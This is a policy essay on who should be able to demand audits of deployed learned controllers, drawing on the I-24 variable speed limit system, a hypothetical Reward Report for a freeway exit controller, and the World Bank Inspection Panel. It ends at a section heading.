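# The Right to Demand an Audit of a Deployed Learned Controller: Who Holds It and on What Grounds

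## Learned controllers and the idea of an audit right

A learned controller is a system that repeatedly chooses actions in the world by a rule it learned from data rather than one an engineer wrote by hand. Engineers have built or proposed such controllers for speed limits, traffic signals, vehicles, data-centre cooling and power grids. The operator is the body that runs the controller and answers for it, usually a company or a public agency, and often has a regulator above it. A system audit is a structured examination of the controller, its data, its effects and its management against stated criteria, ending in findings. An audit right is a power to start a system audit, or to oblige someone to decide, with reasons, whether to start one. The question is who, besides the operator and its regulator, should hold that power over a controller already in use, what they must show, and what must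 happen next.

Learned controllers are still uncommon on public infrastructure. Chen (2025) observed in *Rethinking the Design of Human-Centric AI Systems for Deployment in Transportation* that most state-of-the-art algorithms in research on AI for transportation have never been physically deployed. One that has been deployed sets speed limits in Tennessee.

### A learned controller on Interstate 24

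Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. A 17-mile stretch has 67 overhead gantries, roughly half a mile apart, displaying speed limits that can change every 30 seconds. A driver nearing a traffic jam passes under signs reading 60, 50, 40 and then 30, and has time to slow down before the stopped cars come into view. Drivers who ignore the limits can get a ticket, according to NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor indicating speed limit changes*.

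Since March 8, 2024, a learned rule, called a policy, has set those limits. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. All the gantries share the same policy, which maps each gantry's observation to an action. The observation consists of the traffic speed and occupancy (how much of the time vehicles cover the sensor's spot) at the gantry's own radar sensor, the same two readings from the next sensor upstream, and the limit that the next gantry downstream is about to post. The action is a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The policy sets the limits one gantry at a time, starting with the one furthest downstream.

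Nobody told the software which limit suits which traffic. The Vanderbilt University team wrote a reward function instead, the formula that scores outcomes in training and so fixes what the policy pursues:

reward = w₁ × adaptability + w₂ × safety + w₃ × mobility

The adaptability term penalises a high limit over congested traffic. The safety term favours limits that step down smoothly ahead of a queue, and the mobility term favours high limits when the road is clear. The weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) set how much each term counts. In training, the software tried limits in a traffic simulator and adjusted the policy to raise the total reward, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. The simulation covered two hours of traffic on a seven-mile road with eight gantries and one merging on-ramp, and 5% of drivers obeyed the signs. The number of crashes is an oversight metric, a quantity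 that people monitor but that the reward function leaves out.

Hand-written safeguards can override the policy's choices. One rules out any speed limit more than 10 mph above the limit at the next gantry downstream, and others keep the posted limits close to actual traffic speed and below the legal maximum. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's own choice is posted up to 98% of the time, excluding gantries with a lower legal maximum, which the training did not account for. With those gantries included, the share is 81.3% westbound and 87.4% eastbound. Even without them, it drops to 86.5% in the eastbound peak.

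Retraining means training a new policy, on new data or with a new reward function, to replace the old one. The I-24 policy's training was completed in a simulator, and changes reach the highway as software releases. Each release runs for about a month on live data without controlling the signs, then goes through an acceptance test. The team had put 16 releases through this process by December 2024.

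In its first year the controller made 70 million decisions affecting 55 million trips, according to *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, an anniversary notice from the research network CPS-VO. Zhang and colleagues checked the controller's warnings against speed data from a 4.2-mile stretch covered by 276 cameras. When traffic ahead had dropped below 30 mph, the learned policy displayed the 30 mph warning 88.6% of the time. The figure was 74.4% for the older hand-written rule, which they ran in parallel on the same traffic.

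The crash record is harder to interpret. The most recent official summary, the US Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), gives a 14% fall in crashes as its headline result. That figure covers only crashes at times when the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit, or would have been in the year before the signs existed. These crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Crashes at other times rose 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The monthly total went from 42.0 to 42.3, while traffic on the road grew by 6.6%. The learned policy ran for only about the last three and a half months of the "after" year, which began in June 2023, when the signs went live under the older rule. Zhang and colleagues, who produced the numbers, pooled the two algorithms to enlarge the sample and call the result preliminary.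 Their abstract reports a 26% reduction that does not appear in their crash table.

Gu and Han (2025) evaluated the whole sign system for the state in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, without trying to isolate the algorithm. Using other Nashville highways for comparison, they estimated 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes than would otherwise have occurred. But peak-hour delay per mile rose 41.4% toward Nashville and 9.8% in the other direction. Growing traffic was part of the reason, at least toward Nashville. Safety improved between Briley Parkway and Bell Road and worsened between Bell Road and Old Hickory.

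Even the overall ratio of benefits to costs depends on who calculates it. The operator's evaluation, the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), estimates the benefits at 4.98 times the costs, while Gu and Han estimate them at 1.13 times. The two evaluations assumed different service lives (15 years against 10) and discount rates (3.1% against 7%), and estimated very different yearly crash savings (about $29.8 million against $10.1 million). Both estimates may be honest, but someone who had read only one would have a poor idea of how settled the matter is.

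### Three kinds of feedback

A conventional machine can also perform worse than expected after approval, but a learned controller's effects can change in more ways while its paperwork stays the same. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) distinguish three in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. They wrote about reinforcement learning, the method of trial, reward and adjustment that produced the Nashville policy, but note that ordinary prediction models behave similarly once their owners retrain them on new data.

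A controller's actions affect what it observes next. A thermostat reads the temperature, switches the furnace on, and reads the temperature again; its rule never changes, but its behavior varies with the weather. On I-24, a lower speed limit slows traffic, the radar registers the slower traffic, and the next limit depends on that reading. Each gantry's limit also affects the limit at the gantry upstream. A fixed policy can therefore do something new when it meets traffic that the tests didn't include, and the training road, which had a single on-ramp, left out a lot. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, measured the mismatch between simulated and real traffic data and found the policy robust to it. This finding is good evidence about traffic in early 2024, but weaker evidence about traffic in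 any later year.

In behavioural feedback, a system changes its policy in response to experience. A smart thermostat might change how quickly it fires the furnace because the room kept overshooting its target last week. In the white paper's harder example, a viewer starts watching violent extremist material on a video service, the system learns to offer more of it, and it becomes difficult to say who is responsible for what that viewer now sees. The rule in use is then no longer the one a regulator approved. On I-24, engineers make such changes by hand, through releases. Some of the 16 releases added data feeds or other functions instead of altering the policy, but a yearly audit would have examined only one or two of the versions that ran.

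The third kind, exogenous feedback ("exo-feedback" in the white paper), happens outside the system's specification, when the surrounding world changes in response to the controller. Smart thermostats may change what people consider a comfortable home, which may in turn change a whole region's electrical load. Video makers who learn what a recommender promotes may turn to outrage and conspiracy.

On I-24, staff at the traffic management centre noticed that the signs often react to a crash before anyone reports it. Some now treat an unexpected drop in the speed limits as an alarm and turn a camera to the spot. A future release that reacted differently would therefore affect emergency response, even though nobody designed the policy for that purpose. Gu and Han suggest that commuters who meet no enforcement may get used to ignoring the limits, and the system would then lose much of its effect.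 They found compliance weakest in the fast lane toward Nashville, though they did not show that it was declining. The Tennessee Department of Transportation identifies another risk in the wider system, which also recommends detours. Drivers sent to an emptier road can congest it, then return to the highway and congest that too, sometimes in cycles of under two minutes.

A check before deployment can test the policy only in the conditions its designers thought to simulate, so it can't cover later versions of the policy or drivers who have had two years to get used to the signs. Audits at fixed intervals, which some AI and platform laws require, can cover both, but problems that arise between audits may go unexamined until the next one. If a release in the week after an audit lengthens the queues on one approach, a controller working at I-24's pace will make close to 70 million more decisions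 before the next audit. Aggregate figures can also hide local effects. An auditor who looked only at yearly crash totals for the corridor would miss what happened on the stretch south of Bell Road.

A right for outsiders to demand an audit probably adds least for control and behavioural feedback. Hard-coded safeguards limit what control feedback can do. A month of testing before each release is a check on behavioural feedback, and the operator is better placed than any outsider to carry it out. The right adds most where the feedback is exogenous, because the operator's sensors measure the highway, while the changes happen among drivers, on side streets and in other people's working habits.

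### System audits and other examinations

People use the word "audit" loosely, and several other procedures also examine a running system. They differ in what triggers them and what they can reveal.

| Examination | What starts it | What it examines | How it ends | A question it could settle on I-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An official visit or a schedule | Compliance with set rules at one time and place | A pass, or an order to fix a fault | Do limits ever step down by more than 10 mph between gantries? |
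| Accident investigation | One harmful event | The causes of that event | A finding of cause, often with recommendations | Why did a car crash in the queue behind an earlier crash? |
| Complaint about one decision | A person whom the decision affected | That decision | The decision stands, or changes for that person | Did a driver deserve a ticket under a 40 mph sign? |
| Lawsuit | A claimant with a legal grievance | Whether the defendant broke a legal duty | A judgment, with damages or an order | Does the operator owe compensation for a crash? |
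| System audit | A schedule, a trigger or a demand | The controller, its data, effects and management | Findings about the system | Do the signs shift delay or danger from one stretch to another? |

On January 31, 2024, when the older rule still controlled the signs, a driver hit the car in front in a queue caused by a crash 35 minutes earlier. The gantries upstream had already lowered their limits. An investigator could establish why that collision happened anyway, but one collision can't show whether the signs reduce such collisions in general. To address that question, Gu and Han needed four years of records, which showed 213 secondary crashes in the two years before the signs and 174 in the two years after. Complaints about individual limits can also miss a general problem, because each of several million posted limits may be defensible on its own while the pattern they form does harm.

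Lawsuits can address a pattern, but they need a claimant with a legally recognised injury, who usually has to show that the defendant could have foreseen it. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues suggest that better records of design choices would help by making harms more foreseeable and negligence easier to establish. An audit can begin before there is an injury to sue over, and it need not find anyone at fault.

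An audit's result depends heavily on whose measurements the auditor accepts. When Zhang and colleagues scored the I-24 controller with the same radar data that it uses to operate, its rate of successful warnings was 98.0%. With camera data, the rate was 88.6%. The official crash records are also incomplete. Over about five months, 36% of the crashes that the cameras detected were in neither of the two databases that the state's evaluators used. Outsiders may struggle to get any data at all. Gu and Han, whose work the department sponsored, complained that consultants and contractors held much of the operational data and that access to it was "circuitous". A city or a residents' association is unlikely to find access easier, so a right to an audit is worth little unless the auditor can obtain the records.

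### The parts and strengths of an audit right

An audit right has six parts. The holder is whoever may use it. The trigger is the event, measurement or request that starts the duty to audit or to decide whether to audit. The ground is the reason, with supporting evidence, that the holder must give. The addressee is the operator, regulator or other body that must answer. The duty is what the addressee must do and by when, and the consequence is what follows from the findings or from a refusal.

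Suppose that Smyrna, one of the four cities that the Tennessee department lists as stakeholders in the I-24 project, held such a right. The city council might invoke it by written request, on the ground that peak delay on some stretch had risen by a fifth within a year. The request would go to the department, which might have 60 days to reply. If an audit then found that the signs were responsible, the department might have to change the weights or the safeguards, or publish its reasons for leaving them alone. Each of these choices is open to argument. Vagueness about who holds the right invites disputes over standing before anyone examines the road, and without a set consequence the operator can commission an audit and change nothing.

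Such rights also vary in strength. The weakest is a right to ask for an audit. Anyone can already write a letter, so this right adds something only if it guarantees that the request is received and recorded. It is not an audit right in the strict sense, because the addressee may read the request and do nothing. A right to a reasoned answer is stronger. The addressee may still refuse but has to say why, and the holder can then show the reasons to a court, a legislature or a newspaper. This right has roots in administrative law, which governs public agencies; the white paper cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe for the principle that graver decisions call for fuller reasons. The strongest is a right to the audit itself, under which the addressee must hold an audit if the demand is valid.

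A stronger audit right is not always better. An audit of a system like I-24's would take engineers' time and require access to logs, simulators and crash files, and a right to compel one would attract people with other purposes, such as a vendor who lost the contract or a driver fighting a ticket. Whoever grants the strongest right therefore has to define narrowly who holds it and on what grounds. A right to a reasoned answer can be open to more people and on broader grounds, since a bad request requires only a letter in reply.

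### Reward Reports

For learning systems in particular, the idea appears in a proposal for Reward Reports, which are regularly updated documents that record what a system optimises, whom it affects and when the report must be reviewed. The 2022 white paper introduced them, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) worked them out in detail. They were inspired by model cards, which describe trained models, and datasheets, which describe datasets, but both of these describe their subject at a single point in time. The later paper also notes that many audits only confirm whether a system conforms to an existing standard or regulation, whereas a Reward Report is meant to follow a system's changing effects after deployment.

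"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" proposes a documentation template with six sections. The first names the system's owner, its dates and a contact. The second, on optimisation intent, covers the goal, the performance metrics inside the reward function, the oversight metrics outside it and the known ways the system can fail. The third, on institutions, covers which agencies' roles the system takes over, which other interests it touches and whether people can contest its decisions. The fourth and fifth, on implementation and evaluation, give the engineering details and the test results. The last, on maintenance, contains the schedule for revisiting the report, the events that should prompt an earlier review, and a changelog of what changed and why. The paper presents the changelog as the main difference from other documentation. It includes completed templates for a chatbot, a game-playing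 program, a film recommender and a hypothetical freeway controller.

The audit right is in the maintenance section, under "update triggers". Gilbert and colleagues give two examples of an event serious enough to reopen the report early. One is a performance or oversight metric crossing a safety threshold, and the other is "a defined stakeholder group empowered to demand a system audit". The template does not define the group or specify the grounds on which it could act, the procedure, who would receive the demand, or a deadline. Read literally, the demand is a reason to update a document, and it is unclear whether an audit has to follow.

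The template leaves a lot blank, although a general template for chatbots and highways alike could hardly have filled it in. The Reward Reports project website acknowledges that many questions remain about how the framework applies to different systems. The more serious difficulty is that the people who would face the audit also decide who may demand it, because the template makes the system's designers responsible for keeping the report, with the deploying organisation as its likely owner. A regulator could change this by imposing its own list of groups if it followed the white paper's recommendation to make Reward Reports part of external oversight in safety-critical fields.

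## A worked case: a traffic controller at a freeway exit

Gilbert and colleagues left the stakeholder group in their template undefined, but they also filled in the template for a freeway controller. Their ten-page Reward Report covers "a hypothetical deployment" at the exit from California State Route 24 onto Telegraph Avenue, where Oakland meets Berkeley. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes it in the same words. The road, the cities and Caltrans, the California Department of Transportation, are real. Gilbert and colleagues invented the deployment, the complaints and the meetings, and the contact email is a placeholder. The case therefore can't show that Reward Reports work, but it does show which powers Gilbert and colleagues gave outsiders when they were free to give them any.

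### How the controller works

Project Flow is a testbed in which researchers train automated vehicles in simulated traffic. In *Dissipating stop-and-go waves in closed and open networks via deep reinforcement learning*, Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen used it to reduce stop-and-go waves, the bands of braking that travel backwards through dense traffic. They tested the vehicles only in simulation. On a simulated highway with a merging on-ramp, the waves nearly vanished when automated vehicles made up 10% of the traffic, and 13% more vehicles got through.

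Gilbert and colleagues imagine a similar controller at an exit. Automated cars approaching the exit connect to a central computer over the mobile network. For each connected car, the computer observes the car's speed and lane, the speeds of the vehicles directly ahead and behind, and the time gaps to both. It then recommends how hard the car should accelerate or brake, and the car's own software determines whether to follow the recommendation. By holding back at the right moments, the connected cars smooth the traffic behind them, so the controller also affects the journeys of drivers who never agreed to take part.

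### What the reward counts

At every time step in the simulation, the controller earns a reward:

reward = v_des − |v_des − v| − α × Σ max(h_max − hᵢ, 0)

Here v is the speed of the traffic as a whole, and v_des is the speed the designers want, 25 metres per second (about 55 mph). The time gap between connected car i and the vehicle ahead is hᵢ. A penalty starts when that gap falls below h_max, which is 1 second. The weight of the penalty, α, is 0.1, and Σ adds up the penalties of all the connected cars.

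Suppose traffic is moving at 22 m/s, one connected car is 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front, and the others all keep at least a second. The first term is 25. The second subtracts 3, the shortfall in speed. The third subtracts 0.02, which is 0.1 times the missing 0.2 seconds. The reward for that step is 25 − 3 − 0.02 = 21.98.

The constant first term keeps a policy from gaining by crashing early. A collision ends the simulation, and every step would score zero or less without the constant, so an early crash could lead to a higher total. The constant means that each further step normally adds to the total. The gap penalty is weak by comparison, since a car touching the one in front would reduce the reward by only 0.1, as much as a 0.1 m/s drop in overall speed.

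The formula doesn't record which vehicles are delayed. If overall speed means the average, the reward is the same for 100 vehicles travelling at 22 m/s as for 90 cars at 23 m/s and ten trucks at 13 m/s. If the ten trucks then stop using the exit and drive through a neighbouring town, the average rises to 23 m/s and the reward rises by one point. The simulated road had no side streets, so the policy can't have learned to push trucks onto them. But anyone who judged the running controller by its reward would count the trucks' departure as an improvement.

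The reward also gives little weight to long-term effects. The designers discounted later rewards so that one arriving in a little over two minutes counts half as much as an immediate one, but drivers may take weeks to settle on a new route. Lambert and colleagues expect reward functions in general to omit the harm a system does to its surroundings, which designers can hardly predict. They propose documenting how the surroundings change.

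The Project Flow report lists six oversight metrics for the freeway: vehicles leaving the section per hour, vehicles per metre of road, average speed, average time in the section, the longest time any vehicle spent there, and the length of simulation runs. The longest time could show that a vehicle took much longer than average, but not which vehicle it was. None of the six metrics distinguishes between types of vehicle.

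It is also unclear who chose what to reward. The report says "stakeholders" agreed on the parameters but doesn't name them. A recent proposal for medicine, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), would have researchers list every component of the reward and the stakeholders who helped select it. Here, such a list would have shown whether anyone represented truck drivers.

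### From the first trial to the Diesel Vehicle Taskforce

The changelog has six entries. The first, v0.1, dates from October 8, 2020, when the controller existed only in simulation. Caltrans began a road trial on January 1, 2021 (v0.2). It agreed to meet the Public Works Departments of Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks and to retrain the model after each meeting.

By February 14 (v0.3), the people responsible for the controller's performance had noticed that it was earning less reward on the road than the simulation had predicted. Engineers from Caltrans and the design team considered changing how the simulated drivers behaved, but decided that the 500-metre simulated stretch of freeway was too short for realistic traffic waves to form. They extended it to 800 metres and retrained the policy, and the gap seems to have closed.

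The next problem did not show up in the reward. On April 1 (v0.4), Caltrans told the two cities that the controller was "behavior throttling" diesel vehicles, meaning it slowed them near the exit. The officials agreed to track diesel throughput and congestion. They did not change the controller because accidents and driver complaints had not risen. Retraining was unlikely to fix the fault because the officials kept the same reward and simulated environment.

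At the regular meeting on May 15 (v0.5), officials noted a significant decline in both diesel throughput and diesel congestion on the off-ramp and made no other substantial changes. On its own, less congestion is good news, but officials can't tell from a falling count where the missing trucks have gone.

Residents supplied that information. Complaints about diesel vehicles on residential streets rose quickly around Emeryville, a small city west of the exit, where people noticed slightly more air pollution and much more noise. On June 12 (v0.6), Oakland and Berkeley called an emergency meeting. Caltrans officials reviewed the changelog and concluded that the controller was discouraging diesel drivers from using the exit. The meeting set up a Diesel Vehicle Taskforce to talk to drivers of heavy vehicles and recommend changes within two regular meetings. By then the controller had been running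 for 162 days, and 72 days had passed since Caltrans first reported the slowdown.

The changelog ends there, with the fault still in place and two remedies under discussion. One is to retrain the controller in simulation to handle diesel vehicles properly. The other is a city ordinance limiting diesel traffic on Emeryville's residential streets. On its own, the ordinance would leave truck drivers worse off, because the controller would still delay them at the exit and the law would restrict their detour through residential streets.

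The changelog was useful in June because, without the April entry, officials might not have connected noise in Emeryville with software at a freeway exit. But Gilbert and colleagues wrote both the problem and its explanation, and their officials find the explanation very quickly. The entry includes no truck counts from Emeryville's streets before and after January, and no comparison with another exit, like the comparison Gu and Han made with other highways around Nashville. A real operator could reasonably reply that a navigation app had sent the trucks there.

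### What an auditor would catch

An auditor could find faults in the Project Flow report without visiting the road. The most important is that the report dates the diesel finding inconsistently. The section on failure modes places it in v0.3, from February 14, but in the changelog it first appears under v0.4, from April 1. If the earlier date is right, officials knew about the problem for 118 days, rather than 72, before they set up the taskforce.

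According to the same passage, the fault has been present in every version since v0.1, which ran only in simulation. If so, a test before deployment could have found it. The passage also attributes the discovery of the problem to citizens' complaints. But in the changelog, Caltrans reports the slowdown in April, when complaints had not risen, and its effect on Emeryville came to light through complaints in June. Whether the operator or the public found the fault matters a good deal in deciding how far to rely on the operator's own monitoring.

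The list in v0.6 also omits the diesel metrics, although officials decided in April to add them to the oversight metrics and discussed the results in May. "Diesel" may also be the wrong category. The controller observes speeds, gaps and lanes, and can't directly detect what fuel a vehicle burns. Gilbert and colleagues don't explain why it slowed diesels in particular. Weight is the most likely reason, since they mention elsewhere that heavy vehicles with unusual acceleration may not fit the designers' assumptions. If so, a diesel count would include ordinary diesel cars and miss a loaded electric truck.

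The report also contains an arithmetic error. Each simulation run lasts 3,600 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds, which makes 18,000 steps, but the report gives 1,800. The step count is probably the slip, not the step length. With the discount factor of 0.999, a reward loses half its weight after about 693 steps. At 0.2 seconds a step, that is 139 seconds, which matches the report's "slightly over 2 minutes". If an hour held only 1,800 steps, each would last two seconds and the half-life would be 23 minutes. A reader who trusted the 1,800 could therefore overestimate the policy's time horizon tenfold.

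Smaller faults include a changelog reference to a "computation footprint" section that the report doesn't contain. The formula for simulated drivers omits the minimum gap between stationary vehicles, a parameter listed in the text beneath it. The evaluation section says that the controller's behaviour in v0.6 lies within the desired thresholds on "key performance metrics". This is accurate but would mislead a hurried reader, because the controller can meet those thresholds during the diesel problem, which the metrics don't measure.

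Gilbert and colleagues printed the conflicting dates and the wrong step count in a 2022 workshop version, and both errors were still there in March 2023. They do no harm in an illustrative appendix, but someone investigating a controller in use would start from its dates and step count, and the people who wrote those down are not the most likely to spot the errors.

### Who can do what

The powers in the scenario are uneven, and they don't follow the harm.

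| Party | What it can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Caltrans | Run the controller, update the training data, and decide whether to include public comments in the report | It has agreed to regular meetings and to share data with the two cities |
| Public Works Departments of Oakland and Berkeley | Review and contest the controller's performance about every six weeks | No rule sets out what happens after they contest it |
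| Emeryville residents | Complain to the Oakland and Berkeley departments | They have no seat at the meetings and no right to a reply |
| Diesel drivers | Put their case to the taskforce, from June 12 onwards | The taskforce came after the harm and can only recommend changes |
| Bus passengers, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians | Comment, if Oakland or Berkeley asks for comments | Caltrans may leave their comments out of the report |

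Emeryville is in the oddest position because its residents put up with the noise but had to take their complaints to two other cities, since the agreement covers the cities that share the exit. The departments did not promise to coordinate with Emeryville's officials until the taskforce existed. The report anticipates part of this problem. It warns that the controller could give unequal access to buses, motorcycles, cyclists, homeless pedestrians and heavy vehicles, but the remedy it proposes is more coordination between Caltrans, Oakland and Berkeley, in which none of those groups takes part.

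In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues suggest that surprising behaviour by a learned traffic system may be manageable as long as the people affected can adjust or complain. They worry about a company whose fleet grows to cover a whole city and which then decides, in effect, what burdens the public will bear. The Emeryville story suggests that complaints can fall short on a much smaller scale. The controller at one exit sent trucks into another city, and complaints had to multiply before anyone connected them with it.

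### The review triggers

The Project Flow report lists eleven events that may reopen it between scheduled updates. Whether they amount to an audit right depends on how many of them Caltrans could block or ignore.

| Event | Does it depend on Caltrans's discretion? |
|---|---|
| A collision or near miss in the controlled section | Partly. Caltrans and the cities have discretion over any change that follows |
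| A pressing or significant shift in an oversight metric | Yes. Caltrans decides whether to issue a new report, and it must agree on what counts as significant |
| Behaviour on the road that differs from earlier reports | Not expressly, but Caltrans controls much of the evidence |
| Behaviour in simulation that differs from earlier reports | Not expressly, but someone must have the model and run it |
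| A security breach that violates the agencies' agreement | Not expressly, but Caltrans would probably learn of it first |
| A substantial change in the automated vehicles using the exit | Not expressly, but "substantial" has no definition |
| A new mode of transport with significant traffic at the exit | Partly. Caltrans must agree on what counts as significant |
| A change in the meeting schedule | No. The two cities may shift the schedule slightly |
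| A new city ordinance or Caltrans rule that alters a design assumption | No, if Oakland or Berkeley passes an ordinance |
| A significant change of staff in the Public Works Departments | Partly. Caltrans must agree on what counts as significant |
| A referendum that leads to basic reform of either city's government | No |

Only one of the eleven is expressly at Caltrans's sole discretion, but that one best fits the diesel problem. In May, the officials themselves called the decline in diesel traffic significant. The new report on such a shift should give its size, the version of the controller then in use and Caltrans's best explanation, and propose alternatives if possible. The May entry contains none of these. A numerical threshold set in advance would have made the omission harder to overlook.

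The template's instructions give a demand from a stakeholder group as an example of a trigger. Gilbert and colleagues list eleven triggers directly below those instructions, but neither such a demand nor complaints from the public are among them. The emergency meeting in June did what the triggers should have done, but it happened because two city departments decided to call it.

### Could anyone force an audit?

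If in June Caltrans had blamed a navigation app for the trucks and declined to look further, Emeryville's residents could have complained again. But the diesel drivers would have had no taskforce, because the meeting with Caltrans created it.

Oakland and Berkeley would have been in a better position, though not a strong one. They could have contested the controller's performance, but Caltrans would not have had to give reasons or meet a deadline, and the agreement names nobody to settle a dispute. Caltrans could even have blocked the regular meetings by not attending, since all three agencies must be present. The cities receive the training data and could have hired an analyst to study it, but they have no stated right to the controller itself or its logs.

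The best option for Oakland and Berkeley would have been to pass an ordinance that altered one of the controller's design assumptions, for example by changing the rules for trucks on streets near the exit. Such an ordinance from either council would create a ground for review without Caltrans's consent. Moving a meeting might do the same. Emeryville could not trigger a review in either way, because only ordinances passed by Oakland or Berkeley count. Even then, the review would reopen only the report, and Caltrans could meet its obligation by adding a paragraph to the changelog without anyone examining the controller or counting trucks.

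So no group in the scenario could force an audit that Caltrans opposed. Oakland and Berkeley have regular meetings and a supply of data, which gives them more than a right to ask, but they have no right to a reasoned answer. According to the white paper, Reward Reports will make design choices "auditable by third parties". This one does so in one sense, since anyone can check the step count with a calculator, but that gives outsiders no power to make the operator investigate.

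The case for leaving it that way is fairly convincing for Oakland and Berkeley. The three agencies met often and had a taskforce four weeks after the May meeting. A formal demand might have made them defensive, and the two cities have other business with Caltrans that gives it a reason to listen. The case is much weaker for Emeryville, which had no part in the arrangement, and it relies on a cooperative Caltrans that Gilbert and colleagues wrote into the story. If Emeryville had held a right to a reasoned answer and had also received the April entry, its officials could have asked where the diesel traffic was going before the complaints piled up.

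## Deciding which groups hold the right

Giving the right to "Emeryville" would leave open who could use it. The holder could be the city council, a residents' association, two neighbours whom the trucks keep awake, or an environmental group based elsewhere. Lawmakers have six main ways to choose, and each includes some people who shouldn't hold the right and excludes some who should.

### Anyone, or anyone exposed

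The broadest rule lets anyone demand an audit, requiring at most proof of identity. In practice, it favours people with spare time and experience of writing to officials. It also admits people with private grievances, such as a vendor that lost the contract or a driver who got a ticket, so it suits a right to request an audit better than a right to compel one.

A narrower rule covers anyone exposed to the controller in a stated area or role, such as people who live within a mile of the exit or drive through it for work. A utility bill or a delivery record is enough proof, and the requester doesn't have to show harm. The weakness is that someone must draw the boundary before the effects appear. The agreement at the freeway exit covered the two cities that share it, but the trucks went to a third, Emeryville. A wider boundary would have included Emeryville, along with thousands of people whose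 streets hadn't changed. Lawmakers could instead define the group by measured effects, such as living on a street where truck traffic has risen by a tenth, but then people could demand an audit only where somebody had already counted trucks.

### Two affected people: the World Bank Inspection Panel

A rule that gives the right to a minimum number of affected people doesn't need a geographic boundary, but it does require harm or a threat of harm. The World Bank, which lends governments money for roads, dams and power lines, has used a rule of this kind for decades. Its Inspection Panel, founded in 1993, investigates complaints that the Bank harmed people near a project by breaking its own policies. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) traces the Panel to pressure from communities displaced by Bank projects, especially the Narmada movement against dams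 in India.

Under the resolution that the World Bank (2025) adopted in March of that year, a request must pass six tests:

1. It comes from two or more people with common interests or concerns who are in the borrowing country.
2. It asserts that a serious breach of the Bank's policies has materially harmed them or is likely to.
3. It asserts that the Bank's management knew of the problem and failed to respond adequately.
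4. It does not concern procurement.
5. It arrives within 15 months of the loan's closing date. For projects approved before September 8, 2020, it must arrive before the loan closes or the Bank has paid out 95% of it.
6. The Panel has not already made a recommendation on the matter, unless the request offers new evidence or circumstances.

The Inspection Panel applies the tests on harm and on management's response only to what the request asserts. According to the Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025), requesters don't need to name the policy that the Bank broke and can write in their own language without a form. The Panel rejects anonymous requests, but it will keep requesters' names from the Bank and the borrower.

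A case from eastern Bolivia shows how the tests are applied. In December 2022, the leaders of four Chiquitano indigenous organisations complained about a $230 million project to pave 208 kilometres of gravel road. They feared that a better road would bring settlers, loggers and agribusiness onto land they were still seeking title to. They also alleged sexual abuse by project workers, late pay and poor consultation.

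The Bank's management answered that the road had existed for more than 30 years and that national farming policy, not the paving, was drawing people in. Caltrans could similarly have blamed a navigation app. The Inspection Panel's *Report and Recommendation On a Request for Inspection* (2023) found that the request passed all six tests and recommended an investigation. The Panel did not have to settle the dispute first, because at that stage it looks only for a plausible link between project and harm. On a nine-day visit, its team also heard about problems closer to the road. Villagers said the contractor had blocked the streams that filled their drinking ponds, and the team saw no pedestrian crossings, even outside schools.

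The case predates the 2025 resolution, but the steps were largely the same. The dates of the later steps come from the Inspection Panel's case page, *Santa Cruz Road Corridor Connector Project*.

| Step | Time allowed under the current rules | Bolivian road |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel decides whether to register the request | 15 business days | Received December 19, 2022; registered January 13, 2023 |
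| Management responds | 21 business days | February 15, 2023 |
| The Panel recommends for or against an investigation | 21 business days | March 17, 2023 |
| The Bank's board decides | 10 business days, if no director asks for a discussion | March 31, 2023 |
| Requesters and borrower decide whether to try dispute resolution | 30 business days | No agreement by May 12, 2023 |
| The Panel investigates | A plan within six weeks, then a target of six months | Plan May 16, 2023; report February 12, 2024 |
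| Management proposes remedies and the board votes | Six weeks for the proposal | Approved May 16, 2024 |

The Panel found that management had not ensured that the project's studies examined the possible harm to the Chiquitanos in enough depth, or that the communities were properly consulted. This finding came almost 14 months after the request, and the Panel has no authority to delay or stop construction while it investigates. Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance* reports that the communities say they have still received no redress. The centre advised the requesters, so it is well placed to know this but is not neutral.

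Even when a request passes the tests, the Panel may decline to recommend an investigation if it finds the link to the project implausible, the harm minor or management's response good enough, and it must explain its decision. If it does recommend an investigation, the board has to authorise one and may discuss only the six tests. Two affected people therefore have a right to a reasoned answer, but they get an investigation only if the Panel, an independent body, thinks the matter deserves one.

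The Inspection Panel has received few requests, even though a threshold of two might seem to invite frivolous ones. Its *Cases Receipt*, an online tally, lists 192 cases from 58 countries, or about six a year. The Panel registered 133 and investigated 43. The number may be low partly because people don't know the procedure exists. The Panel also investigates only the Bank, not a borrower's own mistakes. A right to demand an audit of a city's traffic signals directly would probably attract more requests.

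The number test excludes a person who is harmed alone, such as the only wheelchair user on a street. It also lets two people start a process that most of their neighbours oppose. The territorial condition excludes people across a border, who are in the position Emeryville was in.

The rules may soon change. In June 2026 the World Bank (2026) announced that its boards had approved merging the Panel with two other complaint offices. The existing rules will apply in the interim, and the Bank promises not to weaken standards. The Bretton Woods Project article criticizes the boards for deciding before anyone had written the new policy.

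### Speaking for other people

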